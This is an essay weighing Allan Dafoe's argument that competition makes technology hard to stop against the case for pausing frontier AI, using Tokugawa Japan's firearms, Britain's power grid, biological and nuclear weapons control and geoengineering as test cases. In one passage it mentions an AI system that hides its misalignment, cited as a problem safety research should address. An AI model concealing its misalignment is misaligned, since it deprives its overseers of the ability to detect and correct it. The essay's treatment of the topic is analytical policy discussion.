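# Allan Dafoe's argument that technology is unstoppable, and the case for pausing AI

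## Dafoe's argument that competition spreads technology, and what it leaves open to choice

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than individual choices do. Many people want to slow or stop work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A determinist has a reason to expect them to fail, because anyone who holds back will lose ground to competitors who continue.

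There are three kinds of proposal for holding back. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. A slowdown, the subject of public appeals in 2026, means deliberately developing AI more slowly, and its supporters inside AI companies call it "pacing". Relinquishment means giving up a technology, or a line of research, for good or without a set end. Any of these can be unilateral, with one party holding back while its competitors remain free to go on, or coordinated, under an agreement that binds the main competitors. A coordinated approach needs verification, which is some means for the parties to check that the others comply.

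Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a long podcast interview with him in February 2025 under a title describing technology as "unstoppable". His argument there is narrower than the title suggests, and goes back to his doctoral work in the early 2010s and a 2015 paper. Dafoe and the advocates of a pause seem never to have debated each other in print.

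### Who controls technological change?

In his 2015 paper, Dafoe took up a dispute that had gone quiet because one side had largely won it. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several well-known writers described technology as a force with a direction of its own. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", in which people serve as cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", which means roughly whatever works best, and which people choose, but under pressure. Langdon Winner discussed technology as autonomous.

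A later generation, the social constructivists, objected that people's ideas, interests and decisions settle what gets built and used. They argued that anyone who studies an actual decision finds only people making it. They studied dead ends and rival designs, and showed, for instance, that the bicycle did not have to look the way it does. They also had a political complaint, that saying a technology is coming whatever anyone does excuses the people building it. Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in this work, and was taught there that technological determinism was a straw man nobody serious defended.

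In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe reviewed 60 references to see how scholars used the term. He took the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*). He describes the phrase as mainly a critic's term, used to dismiss certain claims. The sample can support a conclusion about how scholars in one field use the phrase, but it is a poor guide to whether determinism is true, since a search for the phrase in those journals will miss economists and historians who find long-run patterns without using it.

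Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it is "a robust empirical finding" that scholars' conclusions vary with the scale they study. Those who do ethnography or write detailed histories of single decisions tend to emphasize choice, while those who look across centuries tend towards determinism. Some constructivists think the determinists are wrong because it is easy, far from the data, to mistake an abstraction for an agent. Dafoe thinks that different scales show different phenomena and that each camp may be right about its own. The pattern is consistent with both explanations, and it would also appear if the people who took up ethnography already believed in choice.

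Dafoe wants to explain regularities that no one seems to have intended. The German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of being devastated in the Second World War. The density of transistors on a chip has risen so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. Some long trends were even bad for the people living through them. The median person's health and welfare probably fell after the adoption of farming and stayed low until the Industrial Revolution, which is hard to explain if history is the sum of what everybody is trying to achieve.

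Dafoe compares the situation to a science of waves. Some researchers study wind, others study thrown rocks, and one eccentric reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others could fairly ask for a mechanism, but they would be wrong to dismiss the report just because no one yet knows how the Moon could pull water. The comparison is limited in a way that matters for AI, because the pressure in Dafoe's theory comes from other groups of people, who, unlike the Moon, can sometimes make agreements.

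### The mechanism

Dafoe calls his proposed mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Military and economic competition rewards societies that adopt useful technologies and displaces those that do not. It runs as follows:

1. A new technology appears. Every group can still take it up, ignore it or forbid it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons.
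3. Pressure from that group reaches the rest. They adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the group that did.
4. Others see this coming and adopt early, before any war or bankruptcy obliges them to.

Dafoe sums this up by extending a saying from the historian Lynn White Jr., who wrote in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door, "and it's military–economic competition that forces us through." White's book did much to create the study of medieval technology, according to *Determined disjunction* (2019), a chapter on its reception.

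The line became a motto against determinism, which is a little odd because the same book traces feudalism to the stirrup. On White's account, stirrups let a rider fight at full charge with a lance, Frankish rulers granted land to men who could fight that way, and a feudal class grew out of the grants. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 that the stirrup had made new methods possible, not inevitable. Dafoe's mechanism is meant to explain how a possible change becomes inevitable. The stirrup also shows how hard that is to explain in a particular case. The military historian Stephen Morillo has argued that cavalry dominated where central government was too weak to train good infantry, which would mean that political conditions led to the dominance of cavalry rather than the reverse.

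Dafoe argues that people feel free to choose despite strong competition because selection works at several levels. Two people can decide for themselves what to build this afternoon. But a way of living needs resources to last and spread, so it faces economic competition, and for most of history it eventually faced a hostile neighbour too. Dafoe's thesis places the natural environment above economic and military competition, because a society fit for trade and war can still ruin the land it depends on. It places culture and individual psychology below them. The higher levels rule out some of what the lower ones allow, sometimes only after generations. In this scheme, the constructivists describe the lower levels correctly, and the 2015 paper treats their theories and Dafoe's own as special cases of one general theory of selection.

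The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, because wars are rare and most societies most of the time are not fighting for survival. Dafoe borrows the idea of "vicarious selection" from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test a model wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another to see which ones crash. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival would do to them and act on that prediction.

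This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. When a country adopts a technology with no enemy in sight, a defender of the theory can always say that it feared a future enemy. Dafoe concedes that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness could explain the adoption equally well. A society that refused an advantageous technology for a long time, with capable rivals nearby, and lost nothing by it would count against the theory. Dafoe looked for a society that had chosen against the competitive advantage and settled on Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms for roughly two centuries until American steamships arrived. He also cites Britain's local power systems, which gave way to a national grid. He says that most cases are less clean than Japan. Such a clear case can show that the mechanism exists, but it is little evidence of how often it prevails. Military examples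 also call for extra care. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians have generally sidestepped determinism as a concept and can fall into it without saying so.

If firms and governments adopt a technology because they expect others to, then the belief that no one can stop it is part of the pressure to adopt it. Dotson (2015), writing on the Silicon Valley doctrine of "permissionless innovation", takes it as well established that determinism has an antidemocratic slant, and asks how people come to think certain technologies unavoidable. Dotson cites Dafoe's paper as a contribution to that question, not as a target. Critics of AI companies make a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Dafoe defines as AI better than humans at most tasks. They say that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the power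 to imagine something else. Dafoe answers that a naive model of what is possible does not help reformers, and that they should put their effort where the system will not push back with equal force. That advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much of the system's force comes from people who have convinced themselves that the technology can't be stopped.

### Where the pressure should be weak

It follows from these steps that an isolated society can go without a useful technology for longer, because competitive pressure takes time to reach it. Wiblin said the sea gave Japan a freedom that a people on the Asian steppe would not have had. Weak competition has a similar effect. Wiblin asked whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really plans its cities out of fear of invasion, and Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. Dafoe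 added that claims about losing ground to an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

The second step can also fail. If a technology gives its users no advantage, no one falls behind by refusing it, however impressive or frightening it is. So a successful ban is evidence against Dafoe's argument only if the banned technology would have given its users an advantage.

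Groups can also escape the competitive pressure by agreeing to hold back. The pressure starts when one group goes ahead alone, so Dafoe's argument predicts trouble for unilateral restraint. It is much weaker against coordinated restraint, provided that verification is good enough to keep anyone from gaining by cheating. Dafoe also says repeatedly that the pressure works "eventually". His theory allows a refusal to last two hundred years, so it does not show that a two-year pause must fail.

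The mechanism also doesn't explain why anyone builds a technology in the first place. Dafoe has a separate argument for that, based on timing. The main ideas behind training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and someone will find whatever others have missed. A breakthrough can therefore hardly come much before that point, and is unlikely to come much after it.

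This argument may be the harder one for supporters of a pause to answer. Dafoe cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, which cuts the cost of training a given model roughly tenfold every two years. A model that costs $100 million would cost about $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. A halt that began with a few large laboratories would soon have to cover many more developers. But these figures assume that research on algorithms continues, and a broad enough pause would slow that research, so training costs would fall more slowly.

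### Timing, order and design

Even if most useful technologies eventually arrive, the order in which they arrive can make a large difference, and Dafoe puts much of his hope in influencing that order. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily stopping either. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Nielsen, 2024).

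Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt. It didn't require the combustion engine, so someone could have designed it before the car and had it ready when cars spread, instead of decades later. The same principle applies to preparing a vaccine ahead of an expected disease, or developing a substitute, such as making solar power cheap early enough to displace fossil fuels.

For this to work, somebody has to foresee two things. The first is that two paths are both viable, and that a modest push would tip development towards the one others are neglecting. Dafoe points out that anyone who reliably knew the next viable step in a technology could build a great business on it, so such openings should be scarce. The second is where each path leads, including the later technologies that branch off from it and their side effects, which he considers extremely hard to foresee.

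Dafoe was more hopeful in an earlier paper he wrote with four others (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022). *Differential technology development* describes anticipating impacts and changing the timing of technologies as both "sometimes viable", and states that "it may be beneficial to delay or halt risk-increasing technologies". This position is difficult to reconcile with a belief that technology is unstoppable.

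In AI, the obvious candidate for a seatbelt is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. But Dafoe questions how much difference his own side has made there. One of the main alignment methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about AGI developed it, but companies also had reason to want it, because an assistant that ignores its user's wishes is a bad product. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that without the safety researchers, the method might have arrived perhaps two years later, when customers wanted it. Wiblin mentioned a harsher version of the worry, that the method made AI more useful and so hastened what its inventors feared.

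The two years are a guess that Dafoe made while arguing against his own view, and he still thinks safety research is a very good bet. Later in the interview, while discussing bad actors using old models, he said that "two years is a long time", because a model that old is far inferior to the best. By that measure, having a safety method two years early is worth a good deal. He concludes that researchers should look for problems the market will not solve in time. His example is a system that hides its misalignment, because that problem might first appear close to the critical period.

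Design is also open to choice, because AGI could take many forms and developers could reach it by different routes. Dafoe would like AI to become good at cooperation early, so that it can help people and states settle disputes before faster technical change strains them. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as holding the opposite view, which favors systems that excel at materials science but stay socially simple, because people could manage those more easily. Both camps take the dangers of AI very seriously, yet they expect opposite results from the same choice, which illustrates how hard Dafoe's second kind of foresight is.

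### What Dafoe says about stopping

The word "unstoppable" comes from the episode's title, and Dafoe does not use it in the conversation. He comes closest when he describes a "seeming inevitability" in the window for certain breakthroughs and predicts that general intelligence "will win out". That prediction compares general AI with narrow AI, which is built for a single task. He argues that people will prefer one system that can do many things, and that training on poetry and history seems to make a model better at philosophy. He calls this something to keep checking, and it does not directly address whether governments could halt the work.

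Dafoe's remarks on coordination bear more directly on a pause. He imagines that researchers have solved 90 per cent of the alignment problem and know that they cannot trust their systems beyond a certain scale. A world able to coordinate could then use AI only as far as was safe. In his second scenario, alignment is perfect but there is no coordination, and great powers build obedient systems and turn them against one another. He concludes that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome, which he flags as a strong claim, made to motivate research on cooperation. Combined with his theory of competition, the claim suggests that a workable halt would have to come from global coordination, since competitors who can bind one another need not race. Dafoe does not draw that conclusion, and he neither endorses nor rejects a pause. He does describe a "win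 condition" in which responsible developers control the best models and use them to defend against misuse of weaker ones, a scenario in which the most advanced AI continues to improve.

After the discussion of determinism, cooperation and AGI, Wiblin said that Dafoe had so far been speaking in a personal capacity, about work done basically before he joined DeepMind, and that he would now question him as a DeepMind employee. DeepMind is one of the companies in the race, and a theory that competition leaves little choice is convenient for any of them. Dafoe's theory predates his job there by years, so the job cannot explain it. His employment is a better reason for caution about his later answers, including one about the protest movement Pause AI.

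Wiblin raised with Dafoe the movement's complaint that companies are exposing everyone to a possible catastrophe without asking, that people outside the United States and Britain have barely any voice, and that Congress or Parliament should at least have to approve the work. Dafoe replied that public concern should be taken seriously and that the remedy is partly education and partly better governance. He spoke of AI's benefits in science and of experiments with citizens' juries. He would not say that companies are proceeding "without any kind of democratic involvement", given a free press, nonprofit research and government bodies such as the AI safety institutes. He hoped that people in Pause AI would find the most productive ways to take part.

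None of this answers the demand for a vote, or the point about people in other countries. A free press lets the public object to a technology, but that is less power than being able to refuse it. Dafoe wanted scientists and policymakers to decide together which safeguards suit very powerful models, which assumes that the models will be built.

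## Japan's guns and Britain's power grid, Dafoe's two examples of delayed adoption

Dafoe's main historical example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Japan had firearms at the start of this period and then "uninvented" them. The government brought everyone who could make guns to one place and paid them not to, until the country lost the skill. Samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order for more than 200 years, and Japan wanted little to do with outsiders. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails, and said he would return with more. About fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji Restoration of 1868, in which a new government, ruling in the emperor's name, set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice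 could last only as long as the West chose not to force it to change.

The story from 1853 onwards holds up well apart from some details. The part about guns is mostly wrong.

### How many guns Japan kept

The story became famous in English through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two centuries after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) admired his account of how guns disappeared without any official ban. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin, who had served in the Korean War, seems to offer Japan's experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Some readers took it that way at once, and the magazine RAIN reviewed the book together with one on nuclear war under the title *Giving Up the Bomb*. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*,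 enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilized life. Perrin saw Japan as evidence that a society can give up a technology, but Dafoe uses much the same story to argue that it cannot do so for ever.

Historians of Japan have rejected Perrin's version since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence, much of it from local lords' counts of the guns in their domains. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, years when Perrin says the Japanese were abandoning them. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, and by 1836 they had 586. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200.

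Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan, most of them left from the civil wars of the sixteenth century. Howell argues that for much of the period people saw guns as farm tools for scaring or killing the animals that ate their crops, and did not use them on one another. Villagers came to treat guns plainly as weapons only from the 1840s, amid fear of masterless samurai and other drifters. The warriors kept their guns too, and made marksmanship a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls. Perrin's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that people largely stopped fighting with guns because there was very little fighting.

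Japan also did not forget how to make guns. Dafoe is right that the government controlled the trade. In 1607 it made Kunitomo, near Lake Biwa, the authorised centre of production, and it later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that they had less reason to sell guns on the side. But smiths in Sakai, a port near Osaka, also kept making guns. Their output reached 3,883 in 1653 and fell to about 500 a year or fewer by around 1700.

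Even then, the Inoue family of Sakai increased its production while the city's older gunsmithing families declined, according to Hayashi's computer-graphics reconstruction of matchlock making, *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (林, 2024). The family's papers, which Sakai City (堺市, 2024) examined with Kansai University, show new orders rising late in the period. Around the same time, a smith named Kunitomo Ikkansai wrote a manual on forging guns and cannon, which the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology describes as the first work to make the technique public. Hayashi dates the craft's collapse to the years after the Meiji Restoration, when Japan was modernising and the smiths turned to blades and tools.

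### Perry's ships and the white flags

According to Dafoe, Perry demonstrated how his cannon could bombard the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted the firing to stop. The story of the flags comes from a letter that Perry supposedly delivered, which survives only in a Japanese text printed in 1910. Three Japanese historians called the letter apocryphal in a 2001 protest against a school textbook. History News Network published their protest as *The Japanese Textbook that Gets American History Wrong*. The historians pointed out that Perry had told the Secretary of the Navy which letters he handed over, that this one was not among them, and that the editors of 1910 had marked the text as doubtful.

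Kimitada Miwa, who introduced the affair to English readers, had taken the same editorial mark as a guarantee that the text was authentic. Miwa (2015), in *Perry's "White Flags" Revisited*, reports the finding that the letter is false and a suggestion that one of Perry's officers delivered the message orally. Yabuki (2017), in *S. Wells Williams' Contribution to the Opening of Japan*, still defends the document, perhaps as a memorandum for Perry's interpreter, but names four historians who reject it. One of them accepts only that the Americans flew white flags while surveying the bay, to show that they wished to negotiate.

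The flags are too doubtful to serve as evidence, but nobody disputes that Perry made a threat. In a letter dated 7 July 1853, which Yabuki quotes, he wrote that he had brought only four of his smaller ships and would return, if necessary, "in the ensuing spring with a much larger force". Two of the four were steam frigates, according to Columbia University's edition of letters from President Millard Fillmore and Perry.

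Perry was also partly bluffing. According to American Heritage's *First Encounter*, he could bombard the capital but was hopelessly outnumbered on land, with no help within reach if the Japanese attacked his landing party. At least 5,000 soldiers lined his route from the wharf, some carrying firearms of a sixteenth-century type.

Those soldiers had guns, but very old ones. Japanese officials had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which was easier to use than a matchlock, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study. The government had also restricted the building of ocean-going ships since the early seventeenth century. Japan still had cannon, and in 1837 used them to drive off the *Morrison*, an unarmed American merchant ship trying to bring home seven shipwrecked Japanese, but these cannon were no match for Perry's squadron. Miwa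 recounts that between Perry's two visits, a merchant near Edo, now Tokyo, noted in his diary that a haulier was carrying tree trunks to the bay to serve as dummy cannon.

Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them, while others went on improving theirs. This is a closer parallel to an AI pause than the story that Japan forgot the gun, because a pause would leave today's models in use and halt work on better ones. Anyone who paused alone would run the same risk as Japan, which had to face a competitor who had continued.

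### Two ways to read the Japanese case

The corrected history fits Dafoe's mechanism at least as well as his own version does, because the pace of change in Japan rose and fell with competition across three periods. In the sixteenth century, when Japanese warlords were fighting one another, smiths in three places were copying Portuguese guns within about two years of first seeing them in 1543. By the 1590s, gunners made up nearly a third of the army that Japan sent to Korea. After the Tokugawa family defeated its last rivals, improvement nearly stopped. Rapid adoption resumed when competition returned from abroad in 1853, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a war. The Tokugawa government also suppressed weapons, however, so it is hard to separate the effect of weak competition from the effect of deliberate control.

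Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, argued that the sea protected Japan, so the country could fall further behind until it was too weak for even the sea to keep it safe. This is plausible, and the sea can explain why no foreign power interrupted the long peace. But it can't explain why the lords inside Japan stopped arming against each other, because the sea was just as wide in 1543, when the Japanese took up guns with enthusiasm.

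The Tokugawa rulers required each lord to spend long periods in Edo and to leave his wife and heir there, in effect as hostages. They posted guards on the roads to stop guns coming into the city and the hostages getting out. They also controlled the gunsmiths, which made it hard for a lord to buy weapons without the government knowing. Enomoto describes further controls on ordinary people. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of the guns in each village, and the villagers themselves decided who could be trusted with one. In one case they refused to renew a man's permission because they judged him selfish. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and when peasants took guns to a protest they used them to signal.

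This suggests a second reading for anyone who favours a global agreement on AI. Restraint lasted for generations while a single authority governed everyone who could have broken it, and it failed when someone arrived whom that authority did not govern. On this reading, Japan is an example of coordinated restraint with fairly good verification, but the coordination covered only Japan. An agreement that covered every capable country would leave no capable outsider to end the restraint.

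Both readings are consistent with the facts, and they agree on why the restraint ended. They differ on whether anyone could reproduce the conditions that made it last. The Tokugawa won their authority in a civil war and kept it by holding hostages, and no group of states negotiating over AI would have anything similar. The shoguns also had a selfish reason to enforce the rules, since an armed lord might overthrow them. This fear proved justified after Perry's arrival forced the government to let the domains rearm against the foreigners, and some of them became strong enough to bring it down.

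The case gives less support to another part of Dafoe's theory, which relies heavily on societies anticipating their rivals. The scholar Aizawa Seishisai wrote in 1825 that only foreign weapons would let Japan resist foreign influence, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan judged the defences of Edo's coast to be poor, but the government did too little about either warning. Dafoe values the Japanese example because the force behind the change was so visible, but it was visible partly because Japan had failed for decades to act on such warnings. If a government can ignore a threat for that long, the pressure to keep up is weaker in the short run than his theory might suggest, even if the consequences come later.

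Falling behind ended the shogunate and the samurai order, but Japan remained independent. Yabuki notes that the treaty Perry obtained in 1854 did not even include a right to trade. Japan had fallen more than two centuries behind in some weapons, and it caught up in about fifty years.

### The British grid

Dafoe's second example comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Britain began with many small electricity systems controlled by towns and districts, which Hughes thought suited a country that valued local government. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when the costs became excessive and Britain adopted more of a national grid.

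That date is too late. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a grid, which was operating by the mid-1930s. Hughes's main book, *Networks of Power*, covers the years from 1880 to 1930. The First World War is a better candidate for the crisis Dafoe has in mind, since wartime demand had shown how badly hundreds of separate systems worked together. But Parliament didn't act until eight years after that war, and then largely to make electricity cheaper. The example is therefore weaker as a case of military pressure, though still a reasonable case of economic pressure.

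Some local control remained after the grid arrived. The new board linked the most efficient power stations and directed their output, but local companies and councils kept selling electricity to their customers until nationalisation in 1948. Competition on cost had made one part of the old system very expensive to keep, and the rest lasted until a government decided to replace it. The British case is therefore also an example of the freedom over design that Dafoe allows for.

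### What two chosen cases can establish

In both of Dafoe's examples, the refusal eventually ended. Such cases are a poor guide to how often competition ends a refusal, because refusals that still hold have no dramatic ending and are easy to overlook. Testing a general law would require listing the technologies that offered a real advantage but that some society rejected, including those it still rejects, and recording how long each refusal lasted and what, if anything, ended it.

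The two examples also provide little evidence of how long a refusal of some other technology could last. In Japan, the length of the refusal depended on how long foreign powers stayed away, and in Britain it depended on how much extra the public would pay for local control, neither of which was a property of the technology itself.

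## Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and geoengineering as cases of restraint

Some researchers have gone looking for refusals that lasted, and they think there are a good many.

*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Maas said his full list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

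Some of Maas's cases may not be examples of restraint. He includes delay from any cause, so he counts the flying shuttle. Weavers worked without it for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. He also counts a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, though Japan kept its guns. He attributes the early decline of the electric car to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the day were a serious handicap regardless of buyers' tastes.

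AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case if someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and work through a set of questions about it. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists eleven cases, including weapons, that the group finds plausible but has not investigated.

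Neither project counts technologies that people tried and failed to hold back, so neither can show how often restraint works. Maas thinks any list probably undercounts restraint because people forget machines that nobody built, but they also forget the ones that engineers dropped as bad ideas.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. The US Army had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He ordered the existing stocks destroyed and allowed only defensive research to continue.

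Accounts differ on how much Nixon thought he was giving up by renouncing biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) reports that his National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed the weapons were unnecessary. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, and there was less agreement than its account suggests. Time's *Defense*, a news report from the week after the announcement, describes Nixon overruling generals who had insisted that the United States must match Soviet capabilities.

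Secret field trials had shown that American biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme. The reviewer finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons had little military use. American planners feared that poorer enemies would adopt them as a cheap substitute for an atomic bomb. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and giving up germ warfare was one way to respond.

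The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

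So the treaty failed to stop the United States' most important competitor. Yet the United States did not restart its own offensive programme, even after its officials began to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. Under Dafoe's mechanism, we would expect pressure to restart it. The most likely reason the pressure was weak is that the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and it still continued its offensive biological programme.

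### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Nixon's decision as a model for other technologies. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. He traced his worry to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998.

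Joy thought the only realistic option was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He called the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". As Joy understood it, the United States had realised that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so terrorists or hostile states could end up with them. A leading country may therefore be safer if it never develops such weapons.

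This is a good argument, and it runs against the usual logic of a race. The leader's own work endangers the leader because others can take the result. The argument applies best when the leader is well ahead and copying is much easier than inventing. It is weaker when a rival can do the hard part alone, as the Soviet Union could.

The precedent also supports Joy's case less than he wanted, because Nixon gave up weapons but kept the defensive research, whereas Joy wanted to restrict knowledge itself. For verification, Joy proposed that scientists adopt strict codes of ethics, according to a news article republished by IATP, an American institute for agriculture and trade policy. Soviet scientists had by then spent about two decades secretly breaking a treaty, which is evidence against relying on conscience. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to Joy, Kurzweil argued that the developments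 were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

### The Baruch Plan and the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons gave their owners an obvious advantage, so they are a harder test of restraint. The most ambitious attempt to control them came in 1946, when only the United States had any. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi studied the attempt for its lessons about later technologies.

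The plan began as a report by a State Department committee, whose expert advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and other fissionable material and carry out all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would have everything if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

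Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had given up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead.

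The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, under which countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months and punish violations under their own laws. Neither side could accept the order of steps in the other's plan. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

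Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was enough to make the plan fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb. Many American officials saw no urgency because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. One war plan was based on the monopoly lasting until 1956, though two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

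Even with goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed where to bomb the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had some reason to fear an attack, because American generals and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell talked of threatening or starting a war before the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons.

For AI, the two authors draw partly hopeful lessons. A frightening technology can bring proposals that would normally look naive into official policy, and hard-headed nationalists may support them. But that support can disappear quickly, secrecy distorts the debate, and negotiating carries risks, such as revealing secrets to a rival. They warn that the episode is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. Private companies do most AI work, and AI already has wide commercial uses. Nuclear tests and supply chains are easier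 to monitor. A country that can be sure of striking back gains little from more warheads, while AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. Most of these differences make control of AI harder.

Governments later achieved more modest controls. The UN's atomic energy commission dissolved in 1952, and a weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear work. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament.

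In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had a reason to stress the dangers of going without one, so the difference from his forecast is only a rough measure of success. A better measure is Maas's count of between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries pursued or considered, most of which they gave up.

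Many of those countries could have built a bomb. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and others, such as South Korea, dropped their plans under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The treaty failed to stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined, withdrew and tested a weapon. This is a real case of restraint with a powerful technology, but it was not a pause, because it restrained the followers while the leaders went on improving their weapons and helped to police everyone else.

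### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Those benefits are estimates for something nobody has tried at scale, and many climate scientists would dispute Heninger's view that the risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming.

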